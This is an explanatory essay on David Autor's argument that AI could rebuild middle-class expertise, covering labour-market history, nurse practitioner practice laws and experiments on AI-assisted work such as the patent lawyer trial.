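# David Autor's argument that AI can rebuild middle-class expertise

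## What expertise is worth, and what computers did to it

David Autor is a labor economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to his MIT Department of Economics page, he studies how technological change and globalization affect jobs, skills, earnings and inequality. He also co-directs the labor studies program at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US organization that circulates economists' working papers.

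In February 2024 Autor published the essay *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, first as a working paper and then in the magazine *Noema*. He argued that AI, used well, could help restore the middle-skill jobs that automation and globalization had removed from the US labor market. He called this a claim about what is attainable, not a forecast. He based it on an account of what makes labor valuable and how computers changed that value over roughly four decades. Most of that account concerns the period before AI, and a reader can accept it without accepting his claims about AI.

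### Why some skills pay and others do not

Autor defines expertise as the knowledge or competence needed to carry out a particular task, such as taking a patient's vital signs, coding an app or catering a meal. Expertise earns a wage premium only when people need it to reach some goal and relatively few workers have it.

Either condition can fail. Farriers, who shoe horses, still have a skill that most people lack, but few customers now need it. Crossing guards are needed, but most people could do the job. Autor compares them with air traffic controllers. Both jobs involve making fast decisions that keep vehicles from killing people, but in 2022 the median air traffic controller in the United States earned $132,250 a year and the median crossing guard $33,380. Autor attributes the gap to training. Controllers need years of education and on-the-job apprenticeship, while most US states require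 no formal training or certification for crossing guards. Most air traffic controllers could therefore fill in for crossing guards, but crossing guards could not fill in for them.

In Autor's view, pay is a poor guide to how useful a job is. He places childcare workers near the bottom of the wage ladder, along with janitors and restaurant servers, because the work requires little training or certification. Parents may need childcare badly, but that meets only one of his two conditions for high pay.

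A skill can be scarce because it takes years to learn or because the law and the profession limit who may practice it. Air traffic control is scarce for both reasons, so the comparison blurs them. Autor does not separate the two when defining expertise, but later describes health care, higher education and law as services "monopolized by guilds of highly educated experts." The difference matters because a tool that makes a skill easier to acquire does not change licensing rules. The scarcity condition also creates a difficulty for any plan to spread expertise widely because, as Autor notes, nobody earns a premium for expertise that everyone has.

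### Artisans, clerks and professionals

Which skills meet both conditions has changed over time, and Autor divides the history into three stages.

Before the Industrial Revolution, skilled artisans made goods by hand. Their work combined procedural skill, which means following well-practiced steps, with expert judgment, which means adapting those steps to the case at hand. A blacksmith who made two muskets from the same design needed both, because no part of one would fit the other, and he had to file and polish each piece to fit its own gun. Artisans spent years in apprenticeship learning to do this.

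Mass production destroyed most of the value of artisans' skill in the 18th and 19th centuries. Factory owners broke the artisans' work into simple steps that workers could carry out by rote using machines. Early factory work required almost no expertise, and owners hired children and unmarried women to do it at very low pay. Autor has some sympathy for the Luddites, the British textile workers who protested against the new machines, because factories wiped out handloom weaving fairly quickly after 1815. Productivity surged, but working-class living standards didn't begin to rise for five decades.

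Autor argues that demand for a new sort of skill eventually raised wages. As industrial equipment grew more complicated, factories needed people trained in machining, welding, dyeing and calibrating instruments. Offices needed typists, bookkeepers, telephone operators and inventory clerks, who stored and moved information by hand. Autor calls the trained skill of these office and production workers mass expertise. It frequently required literacy and numeracy, which a growing share of Americans had as more of them finished high school. Autor credits rising productivity and rising demand for trained workers with building a new middle class in the industrializing countries. The scarcity condition therefore does not mean that pay must fall whenever more people learn a skill. The supply of these skills grew throughout the period, and employers still paid well for them, presumably because demand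 grew at least as fast.

Mass expertise, unlike the artisan's, left out judgment. The management theorist Frederick Winslow Taylor wrote in 1911 that managers should plan each worker's tasks at least a day ahead and, in most cases, provide complete written instructions. Employers in offices and on assembly lines wanted workers who followed rules accurately, and often did not tolerate improvisation. This later left those workers exposed to machines that could follow the same instructions more cheaply.

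In the third stage, after the arrival of computers, the premium moved to what Autor calls elite expertise, the work of doctors, architects, pilots and others who apply both procedure and judgment to specific, high-stakes and often uncertain cases. These professionals resemble artisans more than clerks, since they too learn judgment through years of supervised practice, as doctors do in residency. Autor describes elite experts as typically having college or graduate degrees, yet he includes electricians, few of whom learned their trade at a university. A degree is therefore only a rough marker of the judgment that defines the group.

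### What computers could and could not do

The move from mass to elite expertise depended on what computers could and could not do. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, argued that computers substitute for workers in mental or manual tasks that people can accomplish by following explicit rules. Economists call these tasks routine, which here does not mean dull or frequent. Bookkeeping takes training and concentration, but it is routine because someone can write down all its rules and a programmer can turn them into software. Cleaning houses is repetitive but not routine, because every house presents a slightly different mess and nobody has managed to write full instructions for dealing with all of them.

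In 1937 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that a symbol-processing machine can perform an unlimited variety of tasks, if each task can be codified as a series of steps. Until electronic computers arrived, the human mind was essentially the only tool for such tasks. Autor's (2026) lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the cost of computing fell by a factor of trillions between 1940 and 2006. Bookkeepers and inventory clerks could not compete with computers on cost in tasks that software could do.

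Turing's proviso was a weakness because people do many things without being able to state the steps. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell," and economists call the resulting limit on automation Polanyi's paradox. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and cannot fully put into words. A child learns to ride a bicycle by trial and error, without needing physics, but before AI, a programmer who wanted a robot to ride one had to specify every relevant step and exception in advance.

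Jobs at both ends of the pay scale rely on tacit knowledge. Oncologists use it to choose treatment plans, and lawyers use it to draft briefs. Cooks, cleaners, security guards and care workers also use it, in jobs that call for dexterity, eyesight, simple communication and common sense. Conventional computers could do none of this work, so both groups kept their tasks, but their pay went in different directions.

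Computers cut the time professionals spent finding and organizing information, leaving them more time to interpret it and decide what to do. Professionals could make more decisions, and those decisions became more accurate and thorough. Economists call such a tool a complement, meaning that it raises the value of the work it assists. New competitors could not enter these professions quickly, because becoming a doctor or an engineer takes years. Autor, Mindell and Reynolds (2020), in *The Work of the Future*, noted that US college enrollment among young adults also flattened in the 1980s and 1990s while demand for graduates kept rising, and that the pay advantage of a degree surged.

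Computers did not do service workers' jobs, but they increased the number of people competing for those jobs. People who in earlier decades would have become clerks or machine operators went into kitchen work, cleaning and security instead. Most able-bodied adults can do this work with minimal training, so the newcomers pushed down wages that were already low. Autor relies here on research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Professionals, whose work was also hard to automate, fared better because computers made their judgment more valuable while it stayed scarce. The ability to do service work had never been scarce, which is also why crossing guards earn less than air traffic controllers.

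The pay figures fit this account. According to Autor and colleagues, real earnings of US men with college or postgraduate degrees rose by 25% to 50% between 1980 and 2017. Average weekly earnings of men without a four-year degree fell by 10% to 20% over the same period. Women did better than men at every level of education, but the gap between women with and without degrees also widened. Earnings rose by 40 to 60 percentage points for women with degrees and by no more than 10 for women without.

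Computers concentrated decision-making power by making information abundant, a result few internet enthusiasts expected. They hoped computers would flatten economic hierarchies by giving everybody the information that only insiders used to have. In 2005 Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the browser company Netscape, marveled that a 14-year-old in Romania or Bangalore now had all the information and software needed to apply knowledge freely. Andreessen may well have been right about the information, but Autor argues that information is only an input, and that people pay for the decisions somebody makes with it. A teenager with access to every medical journal still cannot treat a tumor. When an input becomes easy to get, the gains go to whoever has the scarce ability to use it, and in this case those people were already at the top.

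However, this leaves out a lot as an explanation of rising inequality. Germany and Canada adopted the same computers, but inequality there did not change in the same way. Autor had worked on that problem at length before writing the essay.

### The MIT task force of 2020

In the spring of 2018, MIT's president, L. Rafael Reif, commissioned a Task Force on the Work of the Future. A widely cited study had projected that robots or AI could soon perform nearly half of all jobs in industrialized countries, and Reif wanted a realistic account of what technology would do to work. Autor co-chaired the group with David Mindell, a professor of aeronautics and of the history of engineering. Elisabeth Reynolds was its executive director, and more than 20 MIT faculty members took part. The three leaders published the final report in November 2020.

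They found no sign that work was running out. About 63% of the jobs that Americans did in 2018 were in occupations that had not existed in 1940, from wind turbine technician to mental-health counselor. But they were troubled by pay. Between 1948 and 1978, US output per hour rose by 108% and the average compensation of production and nonsupervisory workers rose by 95%. Between 1978 and 2016, output per hour rose another 66%, while the median worker's compensation rose by only 9%. They cautioned that price indexes probably understate the growth in living standards, but did not think that correcting for this would eliminate the gap between productivity and pay.

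They also documented job polarization, in which high-paid and low-paid jobs grow while middle-paid jobs shrink. Production, clerical and sales work declined between 1980 and 2015 for the reasons given above. Among workers without a college degree, middle-paid employment fell in cities relative to other areas by 6 to 8 percentage points for white workers and by 12 to 16 points for Black and Hispanic workers.

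Besides technology, they gave weight to imports from China and to the decay of institutions that had once helped ordinary workers bargain, including unions and the federal minimum wage. International comparisons support this explanation. From 1995 to 2013, productivity outgrew the median wage by 1.3 percentage points a year in the United States and by 0.2 points in Germany, Austria and Norway. Low-skill Americans earned 74% as much as low-skill Canadians and 57% as much as low-skill Germans.

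The report described the AI systems of the time as narrow tools for specific problems and predicted that large effects would take decades. "The sky is not falling, but it is slowly lowering," Autor said in MIT News' *Report outlines route toward better jobs, wider prosperity*. One insurance company in the report had built software to check its law firms' bills. After months of work, the model reached 85% accuracy and began saving millions of dollars a year, and the human auditors moved on to more complex cases. In general, such software led the company to slow its hiring rather than dismiss whole teams.

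The proposals followed from the diagnosis:

- On training, they asked for more federal money for community colleges and for programs that work closely with employers. They pointed to Project QUEST in San Antonio, where a randomized trial found that participants were earning over $5,000 a year more than the control group by the ninth year.
- On job quality, they wanted a federal minimum wage of at least 40% of the national median wage, wider unemployment insurance and stronger bargaining rights.
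- On innovation, they called for more public research spending and for an end to tax rules that favor buying machines over investing in workers.

One of their expectations has already failed. They wrote that polarization would probably not stop soon, citing official projections that home health aides, fast-food workers and restaurant cooks would add the most jobs. *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2025) found that the US labor market is "no longer polarizing." High-paid employment has kept growing, but low-paid employment has declined along with middle-paid employment, and growth in low-paid service jobs has stalled. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is AI already shaking up labor market* (2025), David Deming said that the pace of change appeared to pick up from 2019 onward. These changes do not help middle-paid workers, but they mean that Autor's picture of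 displaced clerks crowding into service work describes the decades after 1980 better than the present.

In his 2024 essay, Autor keeps the task force's diagnosis but changes the remedy. In 2020 he and his two coauthors looked mainly to institutions, writing that "innovation in technology alone will not generate broadly shared gains." They also observed that new technology in health care tended to help highly educated specialists and replace workers with less specialized expertise. In the essay, Autor suggests that AI could instead help people with less elite training make some of the decisions now reserved for specialists.

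The change is mostly one of emphasis. Autor and colleagues had already asked for an innovation agenda aimed at "augmenting (rather than replacing) workers," and Autor still holds in the essay that institutions and incentives mainly decide how societies use a technology. Autor's view of what the machines could do changed more. In 2020 the task force regarded adapting to entirely novel situations as an enormous challenge for AI and a main reason companies still relied on people. By early 2024 Autor was writing that AI could acquire tacit knowledge from examples and take part in expert judgment, the ability that had kept professionals' work out of reach of all earlier computers.

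## Autor's argument, premise by premise

Autor does not number the steps of the 2024 essay. There are five, and the hope for middle-class jobs needs all of them:

1. AI learns from examples and can therefore support expert judgment, which earlier computers could not do.
2. Many workers already have foundational training close to elite work, meaning the training and experience that a person needs to use AI guidance safely on harder tasks.
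3. With AI guidance, these workers could do some of that elite work well.
4. Employers, training bodies and licensing rules would let them do it.
5. The resulting jobs would pay well, and services such as health care, law and education would cost less.

Autor argues most directly for the first premise. He compares a conventional program to a classical musician who plays only the notes on the page, and AI to a jazz player who improvises from experience. He expects AI mainly to advise, coach and alert people who still make the decisions, much as some cars nudge the steering wheel when the driver drifts out of lane. He also considered the AI systems of early 2024 "not trustworthy with facts and numbers," but the rest of his argument does not depend on that weakness.

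Autor cites early experiments with programmers, office writers and customer-service agents as some evidence that less-trained workers would do the work well, but he calls these only "proof-of-concept" examples. The participants improved at their own jobs rather than taking over part of another profession's work.

Autor cites two Federal Reserve economists who estimated that health care prices rose by about 200% and education prices by about 600% over four decades, relative to household incomes. He thinks the rising cost of employing elite experts contributed, and that AI could lower prices by making their expertise less scarce. But expertise is well paid because it is scarce, so he needs some other reason to expect good wages in the new jobs. He comes closest to giving one when he says that demand for health care, education and computer code "appears almost limitless."

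The premises about foundational training and institutions are conditions. Autor insists that workers need the training but doesn't estimate how many have it. He uses nurse practitioners to show that institutions have opened up elite work once before, but he doesn't predict that they will do so again.

### The fuse box and the foundation

Autor uses a home repair to illustrate the role of foundational training. He imagines replacing the fuse box in his 19th-century house with a modern circuit breaker panel, having never touched a pair of electrical pliers. He finds a how-to video on YouTube and starts work. Partway through, he discovers that his fuse box differs slightly from the one in the video, and now he risks a shock or a fire whether he continues or turns back. Someone who already knew how to handle high-voltage circuits, and how to solve problems when a job doesn't go as expected, might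 have found the same video exactly what they needed.

His medical example has the same structure. An experienced medical worker could plausibly learn to use a new type of catheter with AI guidance. An untrained adult might also manage it by following a video, but only if nothing unexpected happened.

These examples support the claim that guidance is dangerous without a foundation, but they don't show that many workers have one, and they narrow the group likely to benefit. Someone who can safely use the fuse-box video already has both procedural knowledge and expert judgment. That person is close to being an electrician, and Autor counts electricians among elite experts. The people he most wants to help are the roughly 60% of US adults without a bachelor's degree, many of whom work in cleaning, security or food service. Jobs that require so little training are unlikely to provide a foundation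 for medicine or law. Some of these workers have skills from earlier jobs, but many would need training first. Autor offers no plan for that in the essay, although the 2020 task force's proposals for community colleges would be an obvious place to start.

A video is also a weak stand-in for AI, as Autor partly concedes. It shows every viewer the same fuse box, whereas an AI system can answer questions about the worker's own. Better guidance should therefore reduce how much a worker has to know beforehand. Physical work, at least, would still require some knowledge, because the worker has to notice what is wrong and carry out the repair by hand. AI mostly helps existing experts if that requirement stays high, and the wage premium disappears if the requirement does. Autor's middle-class jobs lie somewhere between, and he doesn't say in the essay how wide that range is.

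### How nurses came to diagnose and prescribe

Autor's main precedent for opening elite work to other workers is the nurse practitioner (NP), a job that predates AI. NPs are registered nurses with an additional graduate degree who diagnose patients, order and interpret tests, and prescribe drugs, which only physicians used to do.

Physicians had strongly protected their work. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) describes how the American medical profession gained its authority in the early 20th century by standardizing education and licensing. After the Flexner Report of 1910 called for scientific medical training, more than half of US medical schools closed or merged.

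In the early 1960s, a group of nurses and doctors created a new occupation because primary care physicians were running short and registered nurses could do more than their jobs allowed. According to Autor, this took new training programs, a certification system and changes to the rules on who may practice medicine, which the group won only after a hard fight with the American Medical Association, the physicians' main lobby. Chan and Chen add that the reformers also had money for training from the new federal insurance programs, Medicare and Medicaid.

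Autor calls the primary explanation "institutional" and gives information technology a supporting role. He cites a 2012 study in which electronic patient records helped nurse practitioners make better and faster decisions and communicate with other staff. The study gives his claims about AI less support than it may seem to, because the records, like earlier computer systems, supplied information and not judgment.

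The occupation has grown quickly. Autor reports an increase from 81,000 NPs in 2011 to 224,000 in 2022, though he warns that consistent figures are hard to find. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest growing occupations* gives 336,300 jobs in 2025, with median pay of $132,300, and projects 41% growth to 474,100 jobs by 2035, the fastest of any occupation. The 2025 figure isn't directly comparable with Autor's, which cover only full-time wage and salary workers. The number of licensed NPs is higher still, at more than 461,000 according to the American Association of Nurse Practitioners (AANP, 2026), the profession's largest membership body.

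### What the law allows in 2026

Roughly sixty years after the occupation began, US states still disagree about how much nurse practitioners (NPs) may do alone. AANP's *State Practice Environment* sorts the states into three groups. "Full practice" states let NPs evaluate, diagnose, treat and prescribe under the authority of the state nursing board alone. "Reduced practice" states require a career-long agreement with another health provider, or limit where NPs can do some of their work. "Restricted practice" states require career-long supervision, delegation or team management by another provider. Becker's *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (2026) puts 27 states and Washington, D.C., in the full-practice group, 12 states in the reduced and 11 in the restricted, including California, Texas and Florida.

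New rules took effect in 2026 in two states on the reduced list, and physicians' organizations influenced the rules in both. During the Covid emergency, New Jersey had suspended its requirement for agreements between nurses and physicians. In March 2026, the governor signed a law that made the suspension permanent for certain experienced nurses in primary and behavioral health care (State of New Jersey, 2026). The original bill would also have let nurse anesthetists work without physician supervision after 24 months or 2,400 hours. According to the American Society of Anesthesiologists (2026), lawmakers removed that part after a campaign by the state's anesthesiologists.

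Wisconsin's governor vetoed bills in 2022 and 2024 before signing one in 2025. Reynolds (2026), in *Wisconsin lets APRNs practice without physicians*, reports that the state medical society dropped its opposition once the bill included longer supervision, limits on pain procedures and a ban on titles that might lead patients to mistake a nurse for a physician. Nurses must first work 3,840 hours as registered nurses, then another 3,840 in an advanced role with a physician or dentist available for consultation. Each stage must last at least 24 months.

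Even a nurse who meets these conditions may not be independent in practice. Medicare covers an NP's services only if the NP collaborates with a physician, and lawyers cited by Reynolds could not tell whether work under the new law would qualify. Employers may also keep requiring collaboration agreements. The legal right can also be temporary, as in New York, which in May 2026 extended its independent practice rules only until July 2030, as Varel reported in *New York Extends Independent Practice Authority for Nurse Practitioners Through 2030* (2026).

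Still, the general direction is toward more independence. *38th Annual APRN Legislative Update* (Phillips, 2026) found that 23 states changed their laws or regulations on advanced practice nursing in 2025, mostly to widen what these nurses may do. Nine states reported serious difficulties with the supervised period that many states require before nurses can practice independently. Some nurses could not find a supervisor, especially in rural areas, and some faced high fees from supervising physicians.

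This record supports a modest version of Autor's premise about institutions. Institutions can open elite work to another profession on a large scale, but here they took decades and often kept physicians involved. AI would not automatically speed this up. Wisconsin's rule counts hours and months, so a nurse who reached the same standard in half the time with AI support would have to wait just as long.

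### Whether patients do as well

The legal fight is partly about income and partly about safety, and Autor's argument depends on the new workers doing the job well. In the emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration, the federal health system for former soldiers, NPs' patients were younger and healthier to begin with than physicians' patients. They also had shorter stays, lower costs and fewer preventable hospital admissions afterward, but this simple comparison doesn't show that NPs provided better care.

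Chan and Chen avoided this problem by using staffing schedules. The veterans' system let NPs practice without physician supervision from December 2016. Emergency departments set schedules well in advance, so the number of NPs on duty on a given day had little to do with which patients came in. A patient who arrived when more NPs were working was more likely to see one. They used this near-random variation to estimate the effect of being treated by an NP instead of a physician, in 1.1 million visits to 44 departments between January 2017 and January 2020.

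The advantage reversed. NPs increased the length of a visit by 11% and its cost by 7%. They also raised preventable hospitalizations within 30 days by 20% relative to the average. Chan and Chen found no statistically significant difference in deaths. NPs ordered more scans and specialist consultations, which suggests they were less certain about what to do. Some gaps were narrower among providers who had seen more patients, and the gaps in cost and length of stay were smaller for simpler cases.

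This counts against the hope of cheaper services. NPs in the study earned about half as much as physicians, but assigning them a quarter of emergency patients would still have cost the veterans' system a net $129 million a year, because the extra care cost more than the lower salaries saved. Chan and Chen estimate that if NPs took only the least complex quarter of cases, net spending would be about one-fifth of what it would be for cases of average complexity. They also describe mixed results from research on laws that widen NPs' practice, and cite a 2014 study that found a larger supply of NPs had little effect on use of care, access or prices.

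Performance differed more within each profession than it did, on average, between them. In 38% of randomly chosen pairs, the nurse practitioner outperformed the physician. Pay was closely tied to profession but had little to do with individual performance. If that is typical, a nurse who becomes better at diagnosis with AI might not earn more unless her employer or the law also gives her a different role. The veterans' system is a government employer, though, and private practices may reward performance more.

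In *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED*, Jennifer Schmitz, then president of the Emergency Nurses Association, objected to the study's methodology and said it minimized the role of advanced practice nurses. The AMA has used the study in its campaign against independent practice. Writing for the AMA in *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*, Smith said the study "clearly demonstrates" higher costs and lower quality. In the interview that follows, David Chan was more careful: "Professional title is informative, but it is a coarse signal of productivity." He also warned that the results might not apply to primary care.

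Results from primary care are more favorable to NPs, but the evidence is weaker. AANP (2024), in a letter defending the profession against critical news reports, pointed to more than 50 studies showing high-quality care. The randomized trials that Chan and Chen review were mostly small, with short follow-up, and in 2005 reviewers of this literature advised caution about its findings of no difference. Chan and Chen highlight a larger 2025 study by Currie and Zhang, who found that NPs and physician assistants, taken together, may do no worse than physicians in veterans' primary care. However, most of those NPs and assistants worked under physician supervision.

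The emergency study is better evidence about NPs working independently, but it concerns some of the hardest work they do. The research suggests that trained nurses can take over much routine medical care, and that they do worse as cases get harder. It doesn't show whether AI could help with the harder ones. Chan told Smith he would like to see research on whether more training, supervision or decision support could narrow the gap.

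### Where the analogy stops

Nurse practitioners (NPs) are an imperfect model for the middle-class workers Autor has in mind. They usually complete a four-year nursing degree and then at least a master's. Physicians train for about twice as long, including three to seven years of residency, but NPs are still among the most educated workers in the country, and Autor calls them "elite decision-makers." They also come from a well-paid occupation. Registered nurses earned a median wage of $93,600 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, whereas the median for all US occupations a year later was $50,980. Autor's example therefore shows well-paid professionals moving toward the very top, while a security guard or a former clerk would start much further down.

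The NP example is also limited because NPs became established long before generative AI, by studying for longer and passing certification. Their success can't show that software would replace part of that training, which is what would make Autor's proposal different from sending more people to graduate school.

### A scenario with losers

Autor titles the last part of the essay "A Scenario, Not a Forecast." To show that a technology doesn't determine how people use it, he compares North Korea, which has nuclear weapons but no civilian nuclear plants, with Japan, which has dozens of plants but no weapons. He thinks AI has an even wider range of possible uses. In its summary of the essay, the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative writes that AI could restore middle-class work "only if we invest in supporting, not replacing workers." Autor doesn't set out a program for doing that in the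 essay, but he refers readers to other work by himself, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson for practical ideas.

He also accepts that AI will make some expertise worthless. London cab drivers spent years memorizing the city's streets, and navigation apps made that unnecessary. New technology also creates new kinds of expert work, but no economic law guarantees that the gains will equal the losses. Autor cites recent evidence that automation has been outpacing the creation of new work. Even if the two balanced, he writes, the people who lose valuable skills would probably not be the ones whose skills become valuable.

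Autor expects rich countries to run short of workers before they run short of jobs, barring a large change in immigration, because birth rates have fallen across the industrialized world and everyone who will turn 30 in 2053 had already been born when he wrote. He worries about the "devaluation of expertise," a future in which people have only generic labor to sell and most of the wealth goes to the owners of AI patents. His proposal avoids that outcome only if using AI tools well still requires training that not everyone has.

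## Whether AI lets less-trained workers do expert work

Autor's hope for middle-class jobs depends on the testable claim that people with some relevant training can do part of an elite job well when AI guides them. Most experiments on AI at work have tested an easier claim, that AI helps weaker performers catch up with others who do the same kind of work. Fewer researchers have asked people to do work that normally belongs to another occupation, or taken the AI away afterward to see what people could do alone. The results look much better for AI on some of these tests than on others.

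### Catching up within one job

The 2023 studies that Autor cited mostly found that weaker workers gained the most. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. In Noy and Zhang's study of 444 college-educated professionals, those given access to ChatGPT for writing tasks finished faster, and the quality of their work rose by about 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). When 5,172 customer-service agents got an AI assistant, they resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. Novice and lower-skilled agents improved by 30% to 34%, and the most experienced hardly changed.

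Autor's evidence on programmers came from an experiment with Copilot, an AI coding assistant. In three larger field experiments, 4,867 developers with a coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, and again the less experienced gained more. Cruces and colleagues also count Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), who tested GPT-4 on legal tasks, among the studies in which weaker or less experienced workers gained more.

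Autor mentioned one case in which AI failed to improve experts' work. It didn't make radiologists' diagnoses better on average, because the doctors often overrode its confident predictions and deferred to its uncertain ones. Other studies have since found that AI widened gaps in performance. In data on more than 160,000 software developers, the productivity gains went mainly to experienced ones. AI business advice for Kenyan entrepreneurs had no significant average effect on revenue or profit, but it helped those who had been doing well and hurt those who had been doing badly. A plausible reason is that entrepreneurs have to decide for themselves which advice to follow, whereas customer-service agents handle a narrower set of problems.

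Experiments that give everyone the same task also don't account for how professions divide work. Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that a first-year associate at a law firm drafts memos while a partner manages clients and develops strategy. If both draft a memo with AI and the associate improves more, the associate is still no closer to doing the partner's job.

### The same problem at two levels of education

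Employers had selected most of the workers in these studies, so the participants didn't differ much in education. Cruces and colleagues instead recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina, outside any company. 520 had finished high school but completed less than half of any further program, and 654 had completed more than half of a university or technical program.

Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business, such as a cafeteria. They read a short report with text, a table and a chart, then wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

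Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 SD higher than the less educated group. AI closed about three-quarters of this gap, reducing it to 0.139 SD, and the estimate of the remaining gap was too imprecise to distinguish it from zero. AI raised scores by 1.242 SD in the less educated group and by 0.834 SD in the more educated group. Less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it.

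The measurement looks sound. An AI model graded the replies, but two economics students who graded a tenth of them by hand, without knowing who had used AI, gave very similar scores. About 13% of the control group probably used AI against the rules, which, if anything, would make the measured benefit smaller than the true one.

This is good evidence that AI can make up for weaker general skills in reading, reasoning and writing. We can't infer much from it about medicine or law, because Cruces and colleagues deliberately chose a problem that needed no specialist knowledge and made sure that less educated people could finish the task without AI. The attached report contained everything a participant needed. A nurse deciding whether a patient needs surgery has to bring knowledge that isn't in the file.

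### Consultants doing data science

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, came closer to Autor's claim. They gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group work that the firm would normally bring in a data scientist to do. Most of the consultants reported no coding experience. One group got ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, and 20 minutes of training in using it. The control group got equivalent training in Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and other public resources. Consultants then had 90 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn at random from coding, statistics and prediction.

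With ChatGPT, consultants scored 49 percentage points higher than the control group in coding, 20 points higher in statistics and 17 points higher in prediction. As a group, they still fell short of the data scientists who did the same tasks without AI. The sample is 573 consultants in the paper's abstract but 986 in its introduction, with 487 submitting work. Many people evidently dropped out, so these gains may not hold for everyone who started.

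With ChatGPT, consultants who could already code a little did as well as the data scientists in coding and statistics. This fits Autor's view that AI guidance works best for people who already have a foundation, and suggests the foundation can be fairly modest. But coding skill was not randomly assigned, so these consultants may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. On the prediction task, a large gap remained between the ChatGPT users and the data scientists.

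These outsiders were also unusually well prepared. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and an elite firm had hired them to solve problems. The tasks covered only parts of a data science project. A former clerk using the same tool might do much worse on the same tasks, and the trial can't show how much worse.

Afterward, everyone answered technical questions without ChatGPT. The consultants who had used it did no better than the control group, so Wiles and colleagues compare AI to an exoskeleton, which gives its wearer strength only while it is on. But about three hours is a short time to learn statistics, and a longer trial might have found some learning. More worryingly, the ChatGPT users were worse than the control group at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve. People working outside their own field need to know when to distrust the tool, and a few hours of successful use seems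 to have made these consultants overconfident.

### Three months with patent lawyers

Autor and six Google employees then ran a longer test of lasting skill. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) studied patent lawyers, who turn an inventor's notes into an application whose claims define what the patent protects. Drafting applications suits an experiment because lawyers need years of supervised practice to do it well, and other patent lawyers can grade a draft without knowing who wrote it.

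According to Park's *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary of the paper, the researchers approached 24 US law firms that regularly handled Google's patents, and 11 agreed to take part. These firms nominated 156 lawyers, of whom 133 completed the initial setup. The researchers randomly assigned 90 to use InFlow, an unreleased Google writing tool, and 43 to work without it. InFlow could rewrite passages, insert new text, comment on a draft and look for inconsistencies. The AI group used it in their daily work as well as in the test tasks. The control group got access after the three months ended.

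| Task | Who could use AI | Control lawyers who finished | AI-group lawyers who finished | Difference in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting, around day 10 | AI group | 35 of 43 | 70 of 90 | AI group 0.34 SD higher |
| Harder drafting, around day 90 | AI group | 31 of 43 | 67 of 90 | AI group 0.38 SD higher |
| Reviewing a flawed draft, around day 90 | Nobody | 29 of 43 | 62 of 90 | Senior lawyers in the AI group 0.45 SD higher than senior controls; no average difference among juniors |

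Two lawyers from an outside firm, drawn at random from a panel of six, graded each submission without knowing whether its author had used AI. They scored it from 1 to 5 on legal enforceability, technical accuracy, completeness, clarity and strategic ambiguity, which means keeping the claims as broad and flexible as the patent office allows. The two graders' scores correlated at only 0.47 to 0.59, so even experts disagreed a good deal about quality. A 0.34 standard deviation improvement would move a typical lawyer up about 10 percentile points within the control group.

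Junior lawyers gained more than senior ones from drafting with AI, as in the earlier same-job studies. The pattern reversed in the review task, in which the lawyers worked without AI to correct an application full of errors and comment on its strengths and weaknesses. Patent lawyers ordinarily look for words such as "must" and "essential", which can narrow a patent's protection unnecessarily.

Lawyers with at least seven years' experience who had used AI for three months did better on this task than equally senior lawyers who had not. Among the juniors, AI users scored no higher on average than non-users, but their scores varied more, with more strong ones and more weak ones, according to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a summary by Autor and co-author Tanya Rodchenko. In *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*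 (Lichtenberg, 2026), Autor called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer." He said this was because only lawyers who "already had foundational mental models" had improved their underlying skills.

Too few juniors completed the review to support a firm conclusion about them. There were 24, of whom 17 had used AI for three months and 7 had not. A rough calculation gives a margin of error of about 0.9 SD in either direction for the difference between groups this small. The juniors could have gained as much as the seniors did, or lost as much, and the trial might well not have detected it. The same calculation gives a margin of about 0.5 SD for the seniors, so their gain of 0.45 SD is uncertain too, although statistical adjustments can narrow such margins.

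The result for juniors also doesn't show that AI eroded their skills. Junior lawyers in the control group kept practicing law for three months and presumably learned from it. If the estimate is right, the juniors who used AI learned about as much.

Some features of the trial's design make the comparison harder to interpret. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), the trial's public registration, describes a plan to enroll up to 350 lawyers and include review tasks in both rounds. The trial enrolled far fewer, and Park lists a review task only at the end. Without a starting score, the researchers have to rely on random assignment to make the groups comparable, which is risky when one group has seven people. An AI system also wrote the flawed draft, so senior lawyers who had spent three months correcting AI-written text may only have learned to spot the mistakes AI tends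 to make, which is a useful skill but a narrower one than legal judgment.

About a third of the lawyers never completed the review, but the rates were similar in the control group (33%) and the AI group (31%), which makes dropout less of a worry. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, also cautions that three months can't establish effects on a whole career.

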